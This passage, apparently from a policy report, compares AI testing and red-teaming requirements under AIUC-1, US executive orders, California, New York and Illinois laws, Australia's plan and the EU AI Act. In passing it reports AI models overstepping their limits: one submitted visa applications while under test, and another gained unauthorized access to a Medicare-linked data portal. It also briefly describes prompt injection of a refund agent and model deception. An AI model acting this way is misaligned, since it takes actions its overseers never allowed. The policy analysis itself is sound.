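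Paperwork can't replace a test attack on the refund agent, but it is reasonable to do the paperwork first. Written commitments give an auditor something to hold a company to, and an organisation that has never listed its AI systems is unlikely to test the right ones. The retailer's I.T. staff might not know about the summarising tool if nobody had made them write it down.

Supporters of AIUC-1 reply that their standard already combines the two. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls its requirements testable safeguards that an outside assessor can verify. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, points out that before AIUC issues a certificate, an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then face thousands of adversarial prompts. The podcast summary argues that the certificate can't become a formality because a company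 either withstands the attacks or does not. Sensiba and Schellman sell AIUC-1 audits, so they have an interest in this view, but the quarterly tests in the standard's text support much of it.

The reply is weaker on two points. First, a company can still meet some of AIUC-1's requirements with documentation alone. F001 and F002, which cover preventing misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and similar weapons, let a company "implement or document" its guardrails. Second, a large number of prompts doesn't guarantee a demanding test. Schellman describes thousands of scenarios derived from real incidents, so these are attacks somebody has already tried. CAISI's newly written attacks worked far more often than the stock ones, so how demanding a test is depends heavily on whether the testers also write new attacks for the specific agent they are testing.

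A certificate also covers only the configuration the assessors examined. If the retailer buys its agent from a supplier with an AIUC-1 certificate, the supplier's tests may never have included the retailer's refund tool or its $200 limit. AIUC recommends that financial institutions validate each use in their own environment, whatever certificates the provider holds, and reassess it after changes to the model, prompts, tools or permissions. Without such a reassessment, a retailer that switches to a new model the week after a quarterly test would run it for almost three months before outside testers attack it.

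## United States federal policy: from reporting test results to voluntary review

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 is voluntary, but the US government can compel companies to act. From 2023 to January 2025, a federal order required the largest AI developers to give the government their red-teaming results. Since then, the government has relied on agreements, invitations and warnings. The only general federal duty to test AI before using it now applies to federal agencies.

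### Executive Order 14110: a duty to report results

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed agencies, and the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying primarily to the government. The exception was section 4.2, which applied to companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that allows the government to demand information from industry.

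These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests. The order asked NIST to write guidance for such tests. Until the guidance was ready, a company had to report the results of any red teaming it had done on a few specific dangers, such as the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

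The order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports, but it did not require them to run tests. A company that had never red teamed its model could have complied by truthfully reporting that it had no results. The Defense Production Act's penalties (a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both) applied to wilfully refusing to provide information, not to weak testing.

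In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, which ended the duty to report.

### Testing by agreement

NIST's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, had meanwhile begun to get access to models by asking developers for it. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the centre CAISI in June 2025 and kept the testing. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The article called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails.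 Officials said they had renegotiated the agreements reached under Biden, CGTN (2026) reported that month.

The government replaced a reporting requirement with voluntary agreements that give it a closer look at the models. Biden's order required companies to answer questions about their tests, but not to let anyone else run them. Under an agreement, government testers can attack the model themselves. This matters because the results depend so much on who does the attacking, and a company that runs only stock attacks may have little to report. But a developer that doesn't want government testers can decline to sign.

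### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

In spring 2026 the administration drafted an order on reviewing the most capable models before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump cancelled the signing event in May because he disliked the text, and signed a revised version on 2 June. The main change was the length of the review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order gave it 30.

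The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. **Benchmarks.** Officials develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting other officials.
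2. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
3. **Access.** If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. **Early release.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

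Under the order, officials "shall" design the framework, while developers "would be able to" use it. This wording binds officials but not developers, so a developer that ignores all four steps has not violated the order.

The 30 days run up to the model's early release to trusted partners, so the common description of them as a review before release is slightly inaccurate. If a developer planned to give its model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could start on 1 September, two months before the public got access. The order does not specify what happens if the results are alarming. The government could urge the developer to wait, but the order gives it no power to block the release.

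Unlike most of the security tests described so far, the benchmarks are a form of model evaluation. They measure what a model could do to other people's computers, not whether a stranger could take control of the model. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how easily an attacker can get them to ignore their restrictions. Government testers with 30 days of access could examine this too, but the order does not direct them to. A retailer that builds its refund agent on a covered frontier model would not learn from the benchmarks how the agent would respond to fake notes from finance.

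Under Section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The clause prevents agencies from using the order to require that kind of approval. Congress could still create a licence, and a later president could revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

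### A framework that only some companies have seen

The White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics warn that this could distort competition because the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race, and smaller labs are among those unhappy about it. A start-up that has not seen the framework can't plan for the review or tell whether a rival is getting better terms. Selecting trusted partners makes this worse, since early access to a strong model is worth money to the customers who get it and to the developer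 who sells it.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and foreign governments could use a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Without revealing any benchmark questions, the government could publish who may apply, how long each step takes, what kinds of test its staff run and how a developer can dispute a designation. Outsiders can currently answer only two of the five questions about the rule. They know that it binds no developer and that a developer who doesn't take part faces no formal consequence.

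### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

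The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino does not mention red teaming in describing any of the layers, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Layer | What the company should have | Where a red team could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and measures to stop the model from hacking systems in unintended ways | As one way to find out what the model can do and whether the measures hold |
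| Internal checks | A team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems found | As a test of a particular control |
| External assessment | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | As the assessor's method, if the assessor chooses it |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed | Only as a source of findings |

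The third layer is the most open to interpretation. An auditor could review a company's records of its controls, or an evaluator could spend weeks trying to defeat them, and either would seem to fit the description. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could narrow the range of interpretations. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the external layer as work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems function as their designers intended, which would be a broader question than security.

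The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. According to Mascellino, the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A public promise can still have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an independent assessment it never commissioned would risk FTC action. The FTC would be punishing the false statement, not the missing test, so a company that said nothing about its testing would be safer than one that made public claims about it.

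### Whether incident reporting became compulsory in October

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

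That month, after the disclosure that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Some outlets took the warning for a new regulation. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), on a news aggregator, called it a binding mechanism that applied to every AI company without exemption, but also said that the administration had specified neither penalties nor an enforcement process.

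Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, had yet to build the system through which labs would report incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

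A company that ignored the October warning would not be violating a federal incident-reporting rule. Officials cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by issuing a statement. They need a statute that gives an agency the power, and the agency normally has to publish a rule in the *Federal Register* before it can enforce one. Executive Order 14409, the administration's main published text on frontier models, does not require developers to report incidents, and the accord is voluntary. Companies still have a strong reason to comply with the warning, because ignoring it could displease officials who have considerable powers under other laws.

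In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site. This incentive suits a voluntary system better than a compulsory one. The 120 days run until 12 February 2027, so in December 2026 the task force still had time to propose firmer measures. Even a binding version of the October statement would only require companies to report what had gone wrong, not to look for problems beforehand.

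### The duty that falls on agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to important government services. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

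This rule would probably cover the federal benefits office from the discussion of NIST's controls, whose agent reads claimants' emails and releases payments. The office would have to test the agent in a way that reflects the results expected in real use, and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. If it buys the agent and cannot see the code or the model, it would have to test by other means, such as sending queries and observing the answers. It would also have to complete an impact assessment, monitor the agent in use and provide human oversight.

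The memorandum makes testing mandatory but leaves the choice of test largely to the agency. The benefits office could satisfy the requirement by running 500 past claims through the agent and comparing its decisions with those of experienced staff, without sending the agent any malicious emails. That test is worth running because it would show whether the agent wrongly turns people away, but it would not show whether a fraudster can get the agent to pay out.

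The gap is easier to miss because M-25-21 and NIST's security controls use "high-impact" differently. In M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its decisions significantly affect people or important assets. Under NIST's controls, a system is rated high-impact based on the harm a security failure could do, and only systems with that rating require a penetration test. So the benefits office could have a high-impact AI running on a moderate-impact system. It would then have to test the agent's performance, but neither rule would require it to attack the agent.

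The agency largely judges its own testing. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use, with written reasons, if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must report waivers to OMB. If it has no waiver and cannot meet the requirements, it must stop using the AI. This is a heavier consequence than any a frontier developer faces for skipping the review under Executive Order 14409.

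### Is the review really voluntary?

Several law firms have advised clients not to rely too much on the word "voluntary". In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), Ropes & Gray argues that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial system, with classified benchmarks that the NSA administers and a review period that the government manages. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, Taft says participation may become an industry norm and advises developers to start working out whether their models will meet the threshold. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, read the order as a signal that models with advanced cyber capabilities may require closer coordination with the government.

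Developers could face pressure to join the voluntary review for several reasons. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one the government has examined. A developer outside the scheme would have no say in which trusted partners get early access. The government is also a large customer, and the administration that runs the review awards federal contracts. None of these is an order, but a large developer with federal business may conclude that it has little choice.

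This prediction is plausible for a handful of companies but much weaker for AI developers in general. A developer with no federal contracts and no interest in the trusted-partner scheme could release a model without asking anyone, and could cite section 3(c) if an official claimed that the order required a licence. The review does not cover a retailer that rents a model. Compliance officers should therefore record participation as a business decision rather than a legal obligation.

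Informal pressure is also harder for a company to challenge than a statute, which it can read, argue about and contest in court. Officials may never write their expectations down, or may put them in a document the company isn't allowed to see.

### The case against compulsion

The administration's main argument is speed. When Trump cancelled the May signing, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to risk that lead, PBS reports. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote around the same time that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation, according to CGTN. If a developer releases a major model every four months, a compulsory 90-day review would take up most of the time between releases. It would also hold back models that defenders could use to find and fix software flaws.

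Testing methods are another problem. NIST warns in its guidance that current pre-release tests may be inadequate or unsystematic, so Congress might write a method into law that testers would abandon a year later. A compulsory review would also need enough skilled government testers to avoid a backlog.

These are strong objections to long waits and fixed methods. They are weaker against a rule that requires developers to run some adversarial test, document it and show it to a competent outsider, because developers could do most of that work while finishing the model. The companies that signed the accord have already agreed that an independent outsider should assess their controls. Requiring that assessment by law would add little to their burden if they keep their word. It would mainly affect companies that did not sign or do not follow through.

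### Proposals to make testing mandatory

OpenAI was an early advocate of binding rules. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. He also proposed independent audits and specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. A rule requiring models to pass named tests would have been considerably stricter than the executive order that Biden signed five months later. In March 2025 OpenAI's submission to the White House on national AI policy instead proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, coupled with relief from state AI laws.

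The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act probably goes further on testing than any other bill in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request. The tests would include red teaming designed to match or exceed the jailbreaks likely in real use. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

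As introduced, the bill would bar developers from deploying a model if they refuse to participate in the testing programme, but it sets no score that the model must reach. Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight based on the programme's findings. Testing before setting a standard is sensible, given how little agreement there is on what a pass should look like. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

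In June 2026 a bipartisan group circulated a discussion draft of a broader federal framework for AI. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The effect on testing would depend on which laws it suspended and what it put in their place. New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models. If Congress suspended those laws without creating its own testing or disclosure duty, developers would be left with the voluntary review and their own promises.

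## California, New York and Illinois: publishing and auditing what developers test

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that build them. These laws require the largest developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities and then follow what they published, but none requires red teaming. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

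### Who is covered and which dangers count

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits. He described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

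The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. Almost all the duties related to testing apply only to large frontier developers.

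Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
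- evaded the control of its developer or user

The retailer with the refund agent is far below both thresholds. The company that rents it the model may well be above them, but SB 53 does not require that company to test for prompt injections that cost a retailer $200 each. Developers often test for prompt injection anyway, and the retailer should read whatever they publish about it. But it can't assume that a developer in full compliance with SB 53 has tested for prompt injection.

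### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, six of which relate to testing.

| Topic | What the developer must describe | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How it defines and assesses the point at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Where that point lies, and which test shows that a model has reached it |
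| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards based on those assessments | Which safeguards, and how well they have to work |
| Deployment | How it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | What result would stop a release |
| Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards | Which outsiders, and how much time and access they get |
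| Model weights | How it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft and tampering | Whether to run a penetration test on those protections |
| Internal use | How it assesses the risks of using its own models, including a model getting around oversight | The method and depth of the assessment |

The law requires a developer to publish and follow the framework, but on testing itself the developer only has to describe its approach. It could probably satisfy the third-party clause by explaining that it brings in outside testers only for models above a certain capability level.

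Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer can lawfully report that no third parties were involved, unless its framework promised otherwise. Developers can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a model. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

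A summary can leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a test. A developer might report that its model resisted attempts to get help with a bioweapon, without saying whether the testers used old attacks or wrote new ones. CAISI's hijacking experiments suggest that the result means little without this information.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

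### How a published promise becomes a duty

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, publish frameworks. Alder writes, "We red team every release." Birch writes, "We assess every release with methods suited to its capabilities." Each then releases a model after running only a benchmark of its knowledge of dangerous biology.

Alder has broken the law by failing to comply with its own framework, and it would be liable even if the model turned out to be harmless. If its transparency report also states that a red team examined the model, that statement is a second violation unless Alder made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

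Birch has to summarize the benchmark and its results. It has probably complied if it can argue that a benchmark suited this model. Both companies released a model that nobody had tried to attack, but only the one with the better policy faces a penalty.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework called for at a high level of cyber risk. OpenAI denied violating the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

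Alder could also change its promise. SB 53 allows a developer to modify its framework and gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. If Alder dropped the red-teaming sentence on Monday, released the model on Tuesday and published the change three weeks later, its lawyers would argue that it had followed the framework in force on Tuesday. The attorney general would presumably reply that the public version was binding. SB 53 does not clearly say which version applies.

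All of this gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer Birch's wording. But a framework that left out thresholds altogether would not comply, and customers and journalists would notice if a company deleted its commitment to red teaming and had to explain why. These pressures probably matter more to a famous developer than the fine does, but they don't set a legal minimum.

### New York's version

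New York's legislature first approved a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the procedure. An amending act replaced that text with one modelled on SB 53. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same list of topics. But it requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while SB 53 only requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York officials could fairly tell Birch that one sentence about suitable methods is not a detailed description. Publishing a framework that falls short is itself a violation. The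 maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also sets up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Large developers have to file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but not tests. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, developers also have to send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. California has a similar rule.

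Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer doesn't have to file an incident report when a red team deliberately gets a model to lie to its overseers. This exception is sensible because developers would have less reason to run difficult tests if they had to report every alarming result within 72 hours. The developer may still have to summarize the red team's result in its transparency report.

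### What an auditor in Illinois checks

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, with the audit as the prominent exception.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
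| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Test named | None | None | None |
| Outside check | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | The same, plus an annual audit |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
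| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The annual audit in the Illinois act appears to cover the developer's compliance rather than the models themselves. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it that way, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it an "annual compliance audit". DLA Piper, however, calls it an audit of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits" of models, which sounds as if the auditors will test the models. The compliance reading fits the act's structure better, because LegiScan's summary lists third-party evaluations among the topics of the framework and the annual audit as a separate duty.

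In a compliance audit at Alder, the auditor would ask for a list of the year's releases and a red-team report for each. The May model has no report, so the auditor would record a failure. At Birch, the auditor would find a benchmark score and a memo explaining why a benchmark was suitable, and would have few objections. The auditor would not normally attack either model.

The audit can still cover the quality of the tests if the developer has made a promise about it. If Birch's framework committed it to tests "at least as demanding as an attack by a skilled criminal group", an auditor would have to judge how demanding the tests were to confirm compliance. An auditor might also point out that a promise is too vague to check. The audit is therefore most useful when the framework is specific, so developers again have a reason to keep it general.

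This resembles certification under ISO/IEC 42001, where auditors also compare a company's conduct with its own plans. But the Illinois audit is mandatory, and the developer's framework is public. The act also has rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. That is accurate of the developer's conduct, but nobody independently verifies that the model is hard to misuse unless the framework provides for it.

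The audits will need people who understand both record-keeping and frontier models. California is preparing for this with two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how third-party verification organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The registry could help Illinois developers find an auditor. As CIO Dive describes them, neither California law requires developers to hire one.

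### The case for "trust but verify"

The reasoning behind these laws comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, later published a guide to putting the approach into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026). *Trust but Verify* starts from an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies because AI changes so quickly, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious risks.

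Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to reduce this dilemma by generating evidence. The companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work. Later laws can build on what everyone has learned.

The "trust but verify" approach depends heavily on verification, but SB 53 relies much more on trust. The state receives summaries written by the developers. The law protects employees who report dangers, and false statements are punishable if someone discovers them, but state officials have no right under SB 53 to test a model themselves. Singer and colleagues seem to recognize the problem. They call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem"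 and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Three people who worked on the guide have since joined organizations with a stake in the outcome, and the guide discloses all three moves. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53.

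### Transparency or a fixed test

John Bailey defends the same starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Alder's case supports his second point. Before 2026, a company that skipped a promised red team exercise risked embarrassment and perhaps a complaint about deceptive advertising, but now breaking that promise is itself a violation.

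Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more sceptical of leaving decisions to the labs. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) stresses the need to ensure that the labs decide in the public interest. This objection clearly applies to Birch's framework, since the state will judge Birch by a standard that Birch wrote.

Other approaches would not let the developer choose the test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in Congress would put models through a federal testing programme that includes red teaming, and EU law already requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Under either approach, Birch could not have released its model based on a benchmark alone.

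Bailey's point about speed and the White House's case against compulsion are stronger arguments against fixing the test method than against requiring some adversarial test. Lawmakers can also demand more evidence without choosing the test, since the rule on replicable records in New York's original bill would have worked for any method. If the aim is to generate evidence for later laws, dropping that rule was a mistake, because summaries from developers who used different, unstated methods will be hard to compare.

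CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an imperfect consensus emerging across US states and other countries, with continuing disagreement over definitions and scope. Those details strongly affect what developers test. For instance, a definition of harm that starts at 50 casualties leads to very different tests from one that includes ordinary fraud.

### Australia's plan for independent evaluation

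On 10 November 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation that would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

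The announcement came with the results of a review that the government had commissioned in September. OpenAI had reported that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government commissioned the review after that report. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and another was to consider criminal penalties for egregious violations.

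An evaluator with access to Birch's model could discover in a day that it helps with bioweapons, which an auditor in Illinois might never learn from Birch's files. The Australian rule's effect will depend on details that the announcement left open, such as who chooses the evaluator, whether the evaluation must include red teaming, and whether a bad result can stop a release. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported in July that the government expected to bring AI legislation to parliament in early 2027. The frontier safeguards, which won't bind developers until parliament passes them, may follow the same timetable.

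## The EU AI Act on high-risk systems: security required, tests left open

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes testing compulsory for every "high-risk" system. This category covers AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. Refunds to shoppers are not on the list, so these rules would not normally cover the retailer's agent.

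Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. These duties do not apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life. The provider has to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The European Commission's *Article 9* states that "High-risk AI systems shall be tested" to help the provider choose its risk management measures. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

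The provider has to test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A threshold might be that no more than 1% of applicants get a different decision when they submit the same form twice. The provider has to set the threshold before testing, so it can't decide afterwards that a bad result was good enough. But it chooses both the metric and the threshold, so it can still set a threshold that is easy to meet.

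Article 15 covers security. The European Commission's *Article 15* calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", the provider's technical solutions must include measures against these AI-specific problems:

- **Data poisoning:** an attacker manipulates the training data.
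- **Model poisoning:** an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component that the provider builds on.
- **Adversarial examples:** an attacker designs an input to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** an attacker extracts secrets, such as personal data the model learned in training.
- **Model flaws:** the model has a weakness of its own that somebody could exploit.

Article 9 thus requires a process that includes testing, but does not specify which tests, while Article 15 requires an outcome. Neither mentions red teaming, adversarial testing or penetration testing. The omission looks deliberate, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. The 2026 amendments left Articles 9 and 15 unchanged.

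Tests under Article 9 have to ensure compliance with Article 15, which covers security as well as accuracy, so a provider can't measure only how often its system is right. A test probably can't show resilience to attack without attacking the system in some way, but a program that runs a fixed set of attacks could do this without a red team. There is therefore a good argument that the Act requires some adversarial test of most high-risk systems, and a much weaker one that it requires a red team.

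It is unclear how much resilience is enough. "Appropriate level" is close to the kind of phrase that ISO and IEC ban from their standards because nobody can verify it objectively. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. One gap in the article's text is that it tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics" without mentioning cybersecurity.

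### How European standards could fill the gap

The EU usually leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in another way that its system complies. Most providers will probably follow the standard, so a requirement in it could matter almost as much as one in the Act.

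Three drafts are relevant to testing. The letters "prEN" mark a draft European standard.

| Draft | Subject | Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
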